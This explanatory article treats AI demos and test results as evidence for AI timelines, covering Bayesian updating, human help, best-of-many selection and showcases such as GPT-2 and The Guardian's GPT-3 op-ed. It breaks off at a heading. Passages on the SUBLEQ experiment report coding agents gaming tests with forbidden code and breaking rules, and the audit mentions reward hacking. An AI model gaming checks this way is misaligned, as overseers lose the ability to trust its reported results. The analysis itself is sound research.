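# AI demonstrations and test results as evidence for AI timelines

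## What makes a capability result evidence about timelines

An AI timeline is a probability distribution over the date when AI reaches a stated milestone. For example, a forecaster might give the milestone a 20% chance of arriving within three years and a 50% chance of arriving within twelve. Forecasters build timelines from several kinds of evidence, including surveys of researchers and trends in computing power, but much of the public argument is about what AI systems have recently done. When a model wins a medal or builds a working program, some people move their dates earlier, while others see no reason to.

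A forecast's milestone needs to be defined as carefully as its date. Many forecasts concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND, define as systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level across many domains. *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?*, an essay from around the start of 2025, sets the threshold at AI that can cost-effectively replace humans in more than 95% of economic activity. Such wording can greatly change the forecast date. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues discuss, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, and the median for full automation of labour was 2116. Sarma and colleagues also distinguish between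 when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, when widespread products use it, and when it measurably affects the economy or security. A laboratory result is most directly evidence about when the capability first exists.

A capability result is any reported finding about what an AI system did on a task. A demonstration, or demo, is a result that somebody shows because it succeeded or impressed, usually without a count of the failures. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a set way of scoring. In none of these does anyone observe a model's ability directly. A model often works inside a scaffold, the software that gives it tools, memory and repeated turns, and its performance also depends on elicitation, the effort that people spend on prompts, tools and budget to get the best out of it. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*,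 writes the dependence as an equation, which in simplified form is

Y = h(θ; p, r, j) + ε

Here Y is the score, θ the system's underlying ability, p the prompting or agent protocol, r the computing budget for the run, j the judge or scoring procedure, and ε random error. Changing p or r can change Y without changing θ.

### From an output to a date

To get from a result to a date, a forecaster has to accept five claims:

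1. The output occurred as reported.
2. The system produced it unaided.
3. The system produces such outputs reliably.
4. It does so across the other tasks that the milestone requires.
5. The gap that still separates it from the milestone will close at a certain rate.

A forecaster who gives each of the first four claims a 90% probability, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give all four together a probability of only about 66%. That figure does not yet include any estimate of dates.

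Even the claim that a system achieved a result can be wrong. A marking procedure may accept a wrong answer, or a benchmark item may be defective. Costa's audit of published evidence up to August 2026 lists corrections to several well-known benchmarks. It also lists findings of contamination, where test material leaked into training data, and of reward hacking, where a system earns the score without doing the task as intended.

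Another question is whether the system worked unaided, meaning that after the task was set, nobody gave it hints or selected, corrected or edited its output. In late January 2026, a social network called Moltbook, populated by more than a million AI agents, caught the public's attention. Security researchers then found that databases were exposed and, as Sarma and colleagues recount, that people had largely directed the activity. The posts were therefore poor evidence of what agents do by themselves. Picking the best of many attempts is also human help, and it can't be detected from the output.

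An AI system's reliability on a task can be far lower than a single success suggests. Claude Opus 4.6, which the AI company Anthropic released in February 2026, solved 14 of 19 long software tasks at least some of the time but only four reliably, according to *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026), a Planned Obsolescence post by a forecaster at METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities. The tasks came from METR's collection, and each would take a person more than eight hours. The count of 14 is relevant to whether a machine can do such work at all, while the count of four is relevant to whether a company could hand the work over. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) argue more generally in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* that when the underlying chance of success is low, a one-off success may be informative about feasibility but reveal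 little about a typical attempt.

Success on one kind of task may also fail to carry over to another. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), a post from an AI safety research group, compares METR's tasks with software projects that need few new ideas and whose results a system can check easily. It compares time horizons, meaning the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a system completes half the time. The time horizon seemed to be around 20 times longer on the easily checked projects than on METR's tasks, compared with an expected gap of about four times. The post attributes this to an agent's ability to keep finding and fixing its own mistakes when it has a good set of tests. That process breaks down where checking takes judgment, so a large program written by an AI is better evidence about other checkable programs than about choosing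 a research direction.

The rate at which the remaining gap closes is the hardest of the five claims to support, and a single result gives little evidence about it. In July 2025 AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students. Willison (2025) relayed a caution from the mathematician Daniel Litt that contestants spend an average of an hour and a half on each problem, while research takes months or years, and that an AI-generated proof of the Riemann hypothesis was obviously not yet in clear view. This was a fair reading of what the medal showed, and Litt allowed that some of the obstacles might be overcome soon. The gap between contest problems and research was real, but the medal gave no information about how quickly it would close. According to Costa, a forecaster needs a defined target, a quantity against which to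 measure progress (time or training compute, for example) and a rule for deciding when the threshold has been crossed to estimate that rate.

### Bayes' rule and a worked example

Probability theory gives a way to decide how far a result should move a forecast. Call the hypothesis that the milestone arrives within three years "near" and its denial "far". In odds form, Bayes' rule is

odds of near after the result = odds of near before it × (probability of the result if near ÷ probability of the result if far)

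The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. Suppose a forecaster starts with a 20% probability that the milestone is near, which is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. The forecaster then sees an impressive demo, and thinks such a demo had a 0.9 chance of appearing if the milestone is near and a 0.6 chance if it is far. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.6 = 1.5, so the new odds are 0.25 × 1.5 = 0.375, and the new probability is 0.375 ÷ 1.375, or about 27%. The table shows this case and three others, all with invented numbers.

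| What the forecaster learns | Probability if near | Probability if far | Likelihood ratio | 20% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An impressive demo appears | 0.90 | 0.60 | 1.50 | 27% |
| A hand-picked demo appears | 0.95 | 0.85 | 1.12 | 22% |
| The system passes a test fixed in advance | 0.60 | 0.15 | 4.00 | 50% |
| The system fails that test | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.47 | 10.5% |

The hand-picked demo moves the forecast by only two points because it would probably have appeared even if the milestone were far off. A company with a product to launch and thousands of outputs to choose from can almost always find something striking to show. The formula does not include how impressive the result is. The test moves the forecast more because somebody chose it before knowing the outcome, and because systems would seldom pass it if the milestone were far off.

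Before the test runs, the chance of a pass is 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.15, or 24%. The forecast would be 50% after a pass and 10.5% after a failure. The average of these, weighted by the chance of each outcome, is 0.24 × 50% + 0.76 × 10.5%, or 20%, the same as the forecast before the test. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Conservation of Expected Evidence* gives the general rule that the expected value of a probability after seeing the evidence must equal its value before. A forecaster who would raise the forecast after a success must therefore lower it if the success doesn't come. When a success is expected, its absence changes the forecast much more than its arrival does. For instance, if the hand-picked demo had never appeared, the forecast would have fallen from 20% to under 8% on the same numbers.

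A result can't support a view if the opposite result would have supported it equally well. Yudkowsky illustrates this with Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches and in 1631 mocked their accusers for treating both fear and lack of fear as proof of guilt. People make the same mistake about AI when they count every success as a sign of short timelines but blame every failure on bad prompting, or when they count the failures but attribute every success to leaked test questions. The usual protection is to write down beforehand what each outcome would suggest. *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* did this for OpenAI's o3 model before its public release. It would support a fast timeline if o3 consistently impressed people and performed as well in use as it had on mathematics and coding tests, and if at least one more major step in reasoning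 models followed in 2025. Mixed experiences, with little benefit outside mathematics, science and coding and no significant change over the year, would suggest a slower timeline.

A forecaster may still be able to guess which way the next result will move their estimate. In *Predictable updating about AI risk*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2023) describes someone who is 99% sure who won an election and is about to open the newspaper. That person should expect, with 99% confidence, to become slightly more sure. The small chance of a large fall in confidence offsets this likely rise. Carlsmith also shows that nobody should think there is more than a 1 in x chance that their probability will grow x-fold. The forecaster at 20% should therefore see at most a 40% chance of ever reaching 50%.

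People break this limit when they are newly impressed by something they already expected. In April 2023, researchers published a paper about 25 artificial agents that held a Valentine's Day party in a simulated world resembling The Sims. Seeing it made Carlsmith more inclined to believe that we live in a simulation. He then noticed that a year earlier he would have given a very high probability to seeing agents of that kind. His beliefs already reflected that expectation, or should have, and he was counting it again because the example was vivid.

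Treating related results as independent is also double counting. Likelihood ratios can be multiplied only if the results are independent given the hypothesis. Three unrelated demos with likelihood ratios of 1.5 each would raise a 20% probability to about 46%, but three demos of one model from one company are closer to a single demo. Test scores have the same problem. Of the 71 substantive quantitative observations in Costa's audit, 52 came from a single METR programme, whose shared tasks and methods can bias them all in the same direction.

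A timeline forecast depends on the current level of AI ability and the rate of progress, and a result can change beliefs about one without changing beliefs about the other. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts many benchmarks on one scale and estimates that the best models were improving by 0.55 units a year, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. A new model that matches this trend raises the level by about as much as expected, so it should barely change the forecast. One model well above the trend is a surprise about the level and might be a lucky jump, but a second soon afterwards starts to suggest a faster rate. Redwood Research's post follows this pattern. Its author made a small update after one pair of unexpectedly strong models and took more notice when the next release beat expectations again. These and other observations raised the author's probability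 that AI research and development would be fully automated by the end of 2028 from around 15% to just under 30%, which implies a combined likelihood ratio of roughly 2.4. Some results should change neither belief, such as a polished demo of something that last year's models could already do.

### Why success and failure weigh differently

A success shows that a thing is possible under the conditions used, but a failure may show only that nobody asked in the right way. Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, the underlying capacity, from performance, its expression on a particular occasion. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) illustrates how the two can differ with one student who passes a test by cheating and another who knows the material but fails out of anxiety. The paper adds that people who study language models apply the distinction almost entirely to cases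 like the first, to discount successes.

AI systems can fail a test for many reasons other than lacking the ability it is meant to measure. Kapoor and colleagues list agents that fail because they meet a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to keep bots out), exceed a limit on how often they may use a service, or get stuck on a fragile button. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) says that one kind of error that critics have taken for a cognitive limit usually arises because language models receive text in chunks called tokens rather than as letters. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes models that cannot answer a test in the required format but may still show the relevant competence in the probabilities they assign to the possible answers. It also notes that human subjects often get instructions and practice trials while the models get neither. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, argue that small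 changes of phrasing shift scores systematically, so averaging over more questions will not necessarily remove the effect.

Failures are also evidence, and they count for more the harder people tried to get the system to succeed. Suppose a forecaster gives a 50% chance that a system has some ability, and that a system without it always fails. If a system with the ability would fail only one time in ten after thorough elicitation, a failure lowers that probability to about 9%. If it would fail six times in ten on a single hurried prompt, a failure lowers the probability only to about 38%. A long run of failures by people who know the system well and have generous budgets and good tools is therefore strong evidence that the system lacks the ability.

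A single success, with no leaked answers and no human intervention, can establish that a system is able to do a task, because a system without the ability would almost never succeed under those conditions. But it is weak evidence that the system is reliable, weaker evidence that it can do other tasks, and almost no evidence of how long the remaining progress will take.

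## How human help changes what a result shows

*Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems built for research, found that 21 of the 24 working systems it examined had at least one point where a person could step in. For some systems, the only evidence of their stated level of autonomy was the developers' own account.

Human contribution is the part of a result that came from people choosing the task, steering the run, or selecting and editing the output. Forecasters have to account for it because the date when a system could do the work unaided depends on how much of it people are still doing. Someone who only wants the work done may not care who did which part.

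### Tao's Olympiad comparison

The mathematician Terence Tao wrote in July 2025 that what an AI tool can do varies by several orders of magnitude, depending on the resources and assistance it gets and on how people report the results. He objected to the idea that a task is simply within or outside the ability of current tools. Tao was writing in a Mastodon thread about results like the gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad that OpenAI announced the same day. Google DeepMind announced the same score two days later. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted the thread in full in *google and openai get 2025 imo gold* (2025).

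At the Olympiad, each country enters six students. On each of two days they have four and a half hours for three problems, with only pen and paper, and they can't communicate with each other or with their team leader. Tao then imagined changing the rules:

- The students get several days for each problem, or the leader puts them in a machine that makes months or years pass for them during the exam.
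- The leader rewrites the questions in a form that the students find easier.
- The students can use calculators, algebra software, proof-checking software, textbooks and the internet.
- All six work on the same problem together and share their partial progress and dead ends.
- The leader suggests promising approaches and steps in when a student spends too long on a bad one.
- All six hand in solutions to the leader, who submits only the best one for each question.
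- If nobody finds a satisfactory solution, the leader quietly withdraws the team, and no one records that it took part.

The students still write every solution under all of these rules, but Tao argued that a team that might not always reach bronze under normal conditions could reliably reach gold under some of the rules. He therefore warned against simple comparisons between AI models, or between models and contestants, unless someone other than the competing teams had set the test conditions. He also declined to comment on any self-reported result whose methods the company had not disclosed before the competition.

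A later experiment measured part of this. *Achieving Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Reasoning via Simple and Unified Scaling* (2026) describes SU-01, a fairly small model. When it wrote its answers directly, it scored 21 of 42 points on the 2025 Olympiad problems, just above the bronze cutoff of 19. With test-time scaling, which means using more computing power while answering, the same model scored 35, the gold cutoff.

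Mowshowitz accepted Tao's points but thought they mattered mainly for comparing models of similar strength. He argued that even with nearly all of Tao's concessions (excluding internet searches, proof-checking software and hints that give away the first point), almost any high school student would still almost always score zero. That is a good argument against the view that the format explains the whole result, but it is less helpful for estimating the rate of progress. Google DeepMind's score rose by seven points between the 2024 and 2025 Olympiads, while SU-01 gained fourteen from a change in how it ran. A forecaster who compares results from different rules can easily mistake the change of rules for progress.

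### Where people enter

Tao's list covers most of the ways people shape a result. The table adds task choice, training and editing, and lists the disclosure that would correct each misreading.

| What people do | What a reader may wrongly credit to the model | What to disclose |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a task known to suit the model | Ability across the whole field | Who chose the task, when, and from how many candidates |
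| Train the model on similar tasks | Skill at unfamiliar problems | Similar training material, and scores on newer problems |
| Reword the problem | Understanding of the original wording | Both wordings, and how many others people tried |
| Build the scaffold | Work done by the added tools and reference material | The scaffold's contents, and a score without it |
| Hint or correct during the run | Finding the approach and noticing the errors | Every message, and what the helper already knew |
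| Select among outputs | Reliability, and the judgment to recognise a good answer | The number of attempts and successes, and who or what chose |
| Edit the output | The quality of the finished version | The raw output and the changes |
| Stay silent about failures | A high success rate | Every attempt, under a plan published beforehand |

The Erdős problems, a large set of questions associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, show how much the choice of task matters. In January 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro produced proofs for several of them. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), mathematicians generally regard these as relatively easy. Problem 397 was a question from China's 2012 selection test for the Olympiad team. Problem 728 was open, but it was minor and could be solved with known methods. Someone who heard only that AI had solved open Erdős problems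 would probably overestimate how hard they were.

The number of problems tried also matters. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) discusses a project in which an AI system screened 700 conjectures that a database listed as open. Human experts then evaluated the results and classed 13 conjectures as addressed. Five had apparently new solutions that the system found autonomously, and the other eight had solutions already in the literature. Because the 13 include literature searches as well as proofs, and nobody had separately established that all 700 problems were open, 13 out of 700 is not a success rate for proving theorems. Even so, knowing that the system screened 700 conjectures greatly changes how a reader interprets the claim that it solved five.

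Training on similar tasks is part of building a system, so the result still belongs to the system, but the skill may not extend to new problems. *Can Language Models Solve Olympiad Programming?* (Shi, Tang and colleagues, 2024) tested models on 307 problems from the USA Computing Olympiad (USACO), a programming contest with four levels from bronze to platinum. GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, solved 8.7% of them on the first attempt. No model solved any of 36 problems released after the models' training data ended. If GPT-4's success rate had stayed the same on these newer problems, it would have had only about a 4% chance of solving none. But the contest gets harder every year, and GPT-4 had solved only 19% of the bronze problems, 3% of the silver and almost none above that, so a modest rise in difficulty could also explain the zero.

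A result still has some value as evidence when developers have prepared the system for the test. Google DeepMind gave its 2025 Olympiad system a collection of good solutions to mathematics problems and some general hints about Olympiad questions. Mowshowitz pointed out that human contestants do far more specialised preparation.

The wording of a request can make as much difference as a new model. *Enhancing Computer Programming Education with LLMs* (2024) reports that GPT-4o solved 6 of 20 USACO problems with a basic prompt, 11 with a prompt that led it through several steps, and 15 with further instructions added. A prompt written once and used for every problem can reasonably be treated as part of the system, but someone who finds the right wording for one problem after watching the model fail on it has helped to solve that problem. Some Olympiad entrants in 2025 used systems that write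 proofs in a formal language. In Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed*, the mathematician Emily Riehl noted that these systems needed questions written to suit their limitations and still took days.

Shi and colleagues also measured the effect of a scaffold that let a model see how its program had failed on sample tests and try again, and that looked up similar USACO problems with their solutions. GPT-4's score rose from 8.7% to 20.2%. The score of GPT-3.5, an older model, rose from 0.6% to 8.8%, about the same as GPT-4's without the scaffold. Some of the gain came from the stored solutions, which people had written. When the researchers removed critical parts of those solutions, performance fell significantly. The scaffolded score fairly describes what a user with the same library would get, but it overstates what the model can do in a field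 where nobody has written one.

A scaffold can change which of two models looks better. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026) gave two models repeated rounds of automatic retries on the 2025 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for school students. The smaller model led by 360.6 points to 343.9 after one round, but the larger model led by 502.0 to 468.2 after five. The larger model had passed the gold threshold after three rounds.

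Human edits to an AI's output are hard to detect because the finished version contains no record of them. Correcting one false line may make an invalid proof valid. Publishing the raw output helps readers judge whether anyone edited it. OpenAI released its model's 2025 Olympiad proofs in a rough style that one reader, Ernest Davis, compared to an unpractised speaker's informal talk, full of muttered reassurances. That roughness is some evidence that nobody had polished them.

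Checking that an answer is correct doesn't reveal how the system reached it. The Olympiad's president, Gregor Dolinar, confirmed that Google DeepMind's solutions had earned a gold-medal score. But Riehl quoted him as saying that the organisation couldn't validate the methods behind the AI results, including the computing power used and any human involvement.

### The best of many attempts

Selection can make an unreliable system look capable. Suppose that a system succeeds at a task with probability p on each attempt, and that the attempts are independent. All k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so

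chance of at least one success in k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A system that succeeds 5% of the time has about a 92% chance (1 − 0.95^50) of succeeding at least once in 50 attempts. A system that succeeds 1% of the time has about the same chance in 250 attempts.

Selecting the best attempt also removes most of the evidence about reliability. Suppose a forecaster wants to know whether a system succeeds 50% of the time or only 5%. A success on a single attempt is ten times as probable if the rate is 50%. But if somebody ran 50 attempts and showed the best, a success is almost certain at the 50% rate and 92% probable at the 5% rate, so the likelihood ratio is only about 1.08. A report that three of the 50 attempts succeeded would be decisive evidence for the lower rate.

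The calculation depends on the attempts being independent. Attempts by one model often aren't, because the model has the same gaps in its knowledge each time. If a system solves half the tasks in a set on 10% of attempts and never solves the other half, its average success rate is still 5%. But after 50 attempts at each task, it will have solved about 50% of the tasks instead of 92%, and further attempts will hardly help.

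Real results show the same pattern. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) ran a model repeatedly on SWE-bench Lite, a benchmark of software problems. It solved 15.9% with one attempt and 56% with 250. If every problem had a 15.9% chance of being solved on each independent attempt, 250 attempts would have solved practically all of them. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) explains why the model solved fewer. On any single problem that the model can sometimes solve, the chance that every attempt fails falls exponentially with the number of attempts. The average of that chance over many problems can fall much more slowly, because the problems with tiny success rates remain unsolved. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) sets out the correct method, which is to apply the formula to each problem's own success rate and then average the results.

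When a result is picked from several attempts, whether it shows the system's own ability depends on who or what picked it. Riehl compared a model that generates several solutions and picks the strongest to a group of students who work separately and then submit the best answer. Human contestants would also score better under that rule, so the objection to comparing medals is fair. But a model that runs many attempts and chooses among them will do the same for its users. Mowshowitz argued that running attempts in parallel is something AI systems can do in the real world. If a person instead reads 50 outputs and picks the good one, the result depends on that person's ability to recognise it, and a user without the same expertise couldn't get the same result.

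Automatic selection can be done on a very large scale. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) describes a system that could generate up to 50 rounds of 40 candidate programs for each part of an IOI problem, or 2,000 in all, using the official judge's verdicts from earlier rounds. For the ICPC World Finals, a university-level contest, it generated up to 1,000 solutions per problem and filtered them before submission. Under the contest's rules, all of this counts as the system's own work. The same approach would work in ordinary programming only where something else could check the programs as the judge does.

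The checker also has to be accurate. The formula above gives the chance that at least one attempt is correct, but only a perfect checker is sure to find a correct answer when there is one. Suppose 5% of attempts are correct, and a checker accepts all of those but also 10% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 attempts, it would accept 50 correct answers and 95 wrong ones. Only about a third of the accepted answers would be correct, and making more attempts would not raise that share.

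### Repairing a few steps

A small number of corrections can have a large effect on a long task. Suppose a task has 20 steps, a system gets each one right 90% of the time, and errors are independent. It completes the task unaided with probability 0.9^20, or about 12%. Now suppose that a person can repair up to two failed steps. The run succeeds if no steps, one step or two steps fail:

0.9^20 + 20 × 0.1 × 0.9^19 + 190 × 0.1^2 × 0.9^18 ≈ 0.12 + 0.27 + 0.29 = 0.68

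The 190 is the number of ways to choose two steps from 20. The calculation also assumes that the person notices every failure and that each repair works.

Even two repairs in 20 steps are worth reporting. A reader who took 68% for the unaided success rate would infer an error rate of about 2% per step instead of 10%. The mistake grows with longer tasks. On a 40-step task, that reader would expect the system to succeed 46% of the time, when its real chance without help would be about 1.5%.

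Correlated errors change these figures too. Suppose the system gets 98% of steps right in half of all runs and 82% right in the other half, perhaps because it misunderstood the task. The average is still 90%, but unaided success rises from 12% to about 34%, because the failures are concentrated in the bad runs. Success with two repairs falls slightly, from 68% to about 63%, so the person's help makes less difference than the independent calculation suggests. Help can also make more difference than the number of interventions suggests. If one early misunderstanding causes every later error, a single sentence from a person can fix them all, yet it would be counted as one small repair.

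### Help that reveals an ability

Some human help makes a result more informative. Kapoor and colleagues argue that people should step in when an agent meets an obstacle that has little to do with the ability under test, such as a CAPTCHA or a computer fault. Otherwise the run fails and the evaluators learn nothing about the rest of the task. Kapoor and colleagues want evaluators to document precisely when, why and how anyone intervened, but concede that it is hard to separate the agent's performance cleanly from the help it received.

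One practical test is whether someone with no knowledge of the subject could have given the help. Anyone can solve a CAPTCHA or restart a crashed program. In their App Store test, Kapoor and colleagues counted such unavoidable interventions separately from the one they thought the agent should not have needed. Telling a programmer which algorithm to use takes expertise, so this help replaces part of the ability being tested. Even trivial obstacles matter to a forecast of when companies will use a system without staff, because someone has to be available to clear them.

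A test with expert hints can also be informative if researchers give the same help to more than one system. Shi and colleagues took 15 USACO problems that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had never solved with any of the automatic methods in the study. A human tutor who had the solutions then talked each model through its mistakes. The tutor could make general comments, such as that the model was using the wrong algorithm, but could not suggest specific fixes. A model could write at most five programs in a conversation and run one, and it had three attempts at each problem. GPT-4 solved 13 of the 15 problems, while GPT-3.5 solved none.

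The tutor's knowledge can't be the whole explanation, because it didn't help GPT-3.5. GPT-4 could turn a vague criticism into a correct program, while GPT-3.5 kept inventing fixes unrelated to the feedback. Solve rates had not shown this difference, since both models had scored zero on these problems. But 13 of the 15 problems came from the easiest level, and some hints revealed a lot. On one problem about a row of cows, the tutor asked whether GPT-4 could use the cows' natural order to calculate the number of steps directly, which is most of the idea behind the solution. The experiment therefore showed that GPT-4 could carry out an approach it had failed to find.

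### Two agents, alone and with guidance

In *Can You Train a Computer?* (March 2026), the machine-learning researcher Dimitris Papailiopoulos described trying the same research problem with and without substantial guidance. The problem was whether a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, could learn from examples to behave as a general-purpose computer. The computer runs SUBLEQ, a language whose only instruction subtracts one stored number from another and jumps to a different place in the program if the result is zero or less. That instruction can express any program, given enough memory. Papailiopoulos's group had already built such a transformer by setting its weights (its internal numbers) by hand. A student had then spent a couple of weeks trying to train one and failed.

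Papailiopoulos gave the same instructions to two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. They could train the network or set its weights by hand, but they could not write SUBLEQ's rules into the surrounding program. To pass, the network had to score at least 99% on single instructions, short programs, longer programs such as Fibonacci and integer division, and random programs.

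Both agents tried training first and failed. Codex then added ordinary program code to the network, one shortcut at a time, until the code was making the key decisions. This version passed the tests. Claude Code also replaced parts of the transformer with ordinary arithmetic. When Papailiopoulos asked whether one of these parts belonged in a real transformer, it replied that it didn't, and rebuilt the network properly with weights set by hand rather than trained. That version passed and was within the rules. Kapoor and colleagues summarise this round as fully autonomous, with both agents failing and gaming the tests. Papailiopoulos's own account differs slightly, because Claude Code produced its legitimate version only after a human challenge.

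In the second round, Papailiopoulos wanted a trained computer and began steering the coding agents. He sent Codex about 26 messages over two sessions, mostly telling it to do things like try a bigger model or train for longer. He sent Claude Code 22 messages in one session, several of which contained ideas. Twice he caught it breaking the rules and corrected it. In the most important message, he suggested splitting large numbers into bytes, which reduced the number of symbols the network had to handle from about 65,000 to 256. Papailiopoulos called this arguably the main reason training worked.

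Claude Code then trained a standard transformer with 4.9 million parameters to operate a small computer with 32 memory cells. The transformer executed all of the roughly 3,700 unseen single steps correctly. Although it was trained only on single steps, it also got more than 99.5% of about 800 runs of unseen programs right, including a square root that took 61 steps. Codex worked for about 36 hours and produced 27 versions, but none reached 99% on the tests, and its network still relied on forbidden code.

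| | First round, little or no guidance | Second round, with guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Training failed; after a challenge, built a valid network by hand | Trained a working network after 22 messages, some with key ideas |
| Codex | Training failed; passed the tests with forbidden code | Fell short of 99% after about 26 messages, mostly encouragement |

Claude Code failed to train a computer in the round without research advice and succeeded in the round with it. The agent did all of the engineering and contributed some ideas about how to order the training, while Papailiopoulos supplied much of the direction and made sure the agent stayed within the rules. Someone who saw only the finished network might have concluded that an AI agent had solved on its own a problem that had defeated a graduate student.

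The experiment was still very small, with one run in each condition, and Papailiopoulos called it messy. The second round also gave Claude Code more time and a smaller version of the machine, so the advice may not account for the whole difference. A cleaner test would give several runs the same budget and machine, and provide the byte suggestion to only half of them. The experiment is even weaker evidence about which agent is better. Codex was attempting a harder version, with numbers up to about 8 million instead of 127, and it got less useful help. Papailiopoulos would reject that comparison in a scientific paper, and he expected that Codex would have succeeded with the same steering.

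A summary of human involvement can mislead. Codex, for example, received more messages than Claude Code but much less help. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) proposes grading scientific systems from 0 to 5 by how much people intervene, where 0 is an ordinary computing tool and 5 is a system that chooses important problems and solves them without human intervention. At level 2, a system combines several scientific tasks while people repeatedly select, approve or pass on information. Both agents' second rounds would probably fall at about that level. A reader could learn from the grade that neither agent worked alone, but would have to read the messages to find out where the byte idea came from.

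### Assisted results as early signs

An assisted success can be evidence about the future even when it overstates what the system can do today. If people supply certain parts of a task and the system completes the rest, developers know what remains to be automated. Kapoor and colleagues make a related argument that systems should be tested under favourable conditions, because what is possible today with support may soon be widespread, and an early warning gives companies and governments time to prepare.

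Automation is likely to replace a human hint when the system sometimes finds the right approach on its own and a checker can recognize a success. Suppose a problem has ten plausible approaches, only one of which works, and a system that starts on the right one succeeds half the time. If it chooses at random, its success rate is 5%. A hint that identifies the right approach raises this to 50%. But 50 unaided attempts have a 92% chance of including at least one success, which an automatic checker could pick out, so computing power can replace the hint. If the system never considers the right approach, more attempts won't help, and progress requires a better model or scaffold.

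By this reasoning, the byte suggestion in Papailiopoulos's experiment looks fairly easy to automate. An agent could try several ways of representing numbers and measure which one trains best. Keeping the agents honest looks harder, because the tests accepted Codex's forbidden code and telling Codex to stop cheating didn't work. But both agents admitted their shortcuts when Papailiopoulos asked, so a second agent that inspects the work and asks questions might take over some of the supervision.

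In competitive programming, an assisted result preceded unaided success. In 2024, GPT-4 needed a human tutor to solve a handful of mostly bronze-level USACO problems. By 19 November 2026, Vals AI's *IOI* (2026), a public leaderboard, listed two models, Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra, with scores of 100% on problems from the International Olympiad in Informatics. The tutoring result was a useful sign even though it depended on human help. But the progress came from newer models rather than from GPT-4, and a forecaster might have predicted much of it from the general trend.

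The example also can't show how long unaided success usually takes to follow assisted success, because in this case it did follow. Measuring that would require listing the assisted results published in a given year, including the forgotten ones, and recording whether a later system reproduced each one without help and, if so, how long that took.

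## Public showcases and selected examples

Most people learn about new AI abilities from examples chosen by a company or newspaper. To use one in a forecast, a reader has to find out what people did to produce it and how much of that they disclosed.

### GPT-2's unicorns

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) presented several passages in which the model continued an opening written by a person. The most famous opening described scientists finding a herd of English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. GPT-2 continued it as a news story with quotations from a scientist named Pérez. In the excerpt reprinted by The Seattle Review of Books (2019), Pérez suggests DNA tests to settle whether the unicorns descend from a lost alien race.

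OpenAI labelled the unicorn story as the product of ten tries. In a footnote, it acknowledged that staff had chosen the samples by hand, though they believed the choice was "not too unrepresentative". According to OpenAI, the model wrote something reasonable about half the time on topics common in its training data, such as Brexit, and could do badly on technical ones. The model also repeated itself, changed the subject abruptly and sometimes described fires burning under water.

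These disclosures let a reader roughly estimate the success rate. If the staff stopped at the first good story, needing ten tries would be about 40 times as likely if the success rate were 10% as it would be if the rate were 50%. A forecaster could conclude that a machine could now write a page of coherent prose on an odd subject, but probably not on most attempts.

The same announcement included results that were less exciting but more useful for forecasting, because anyone could compare the next model with them. On the Winograd Schema Challenge, which tests whether a system can work out what a pronoun refers to, GPT-2 scored 70.7%. The previous record was 63.7%, and people score above 92%. At first, outsiders could not generate their own stories with the full model, because OpenAI feared misuse and released only a much smaller version. In May 2019, OpenAI published about 250,000 outputs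 for each model size and sampling setting, which let researchers read text that nobody had hand-picked.

### The Guardian's robot article

On 8 September 2020 The Guardian ran an opinion piece headlined "A robot wrote this entire article. Are you scared yet, human?" The robot was GPT-3, GPT-2's much larger successor. People had given it an introduction to continue and asked for about 500 words on why humans have nothing to fear from AI. GPT-3 produced eight essays. Veena S (2020) pointed out in a fact check that the newspaper then took the best parts of each, cut lines and paragraphs, and rearranged some of what remained.

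The Guardian disclosed all this in a note beneath the article. The Next Web's *The Guardian's GPT-3-generated article is everything wrong with AI media hype* (2020) objected on the day of publication that the note undermined the headline. The newspaper said in its defence that it could have run any one of the essays whole and, as Futurism quotes it, that editing took less time than for many human op-eds. An essay from NYU ITP, a graduate programme at New York University, asked why the newspaper hadn't published one of the essays whole.

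The question matters because splicing essays together is a much stronger form of selection than choosing the best one. Suppose an essay has eight paragraphs and GPT-3 has an independent 50% chance of writing each one acceptably. The chance that at least one of eight essays is acceptable throughout is only about 3%. If an editor can take the best version of each paragraph from any of the eight essays, the chance that all eight paragraphs are acceptable is about 97%. Real paragraphs from different essays won't always fit together, so the real difference would be smaller.

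The article was therefore fair evidence that GPT-3 could write good paragraphs on request, but poor evidence that it could sustain an argument for 500 words. Readers could easily have checked this if the editors had printed the eight raw essays. ChatGPT appeared two years later, and chatbots were soon writing whole essays of this length in one attempt. Readers who took the headline literally were wrong about GPT-3, but they may have been less surprised by these later chatbots than readers who dismissed the article as the editors' work.

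### Google's Gemini video

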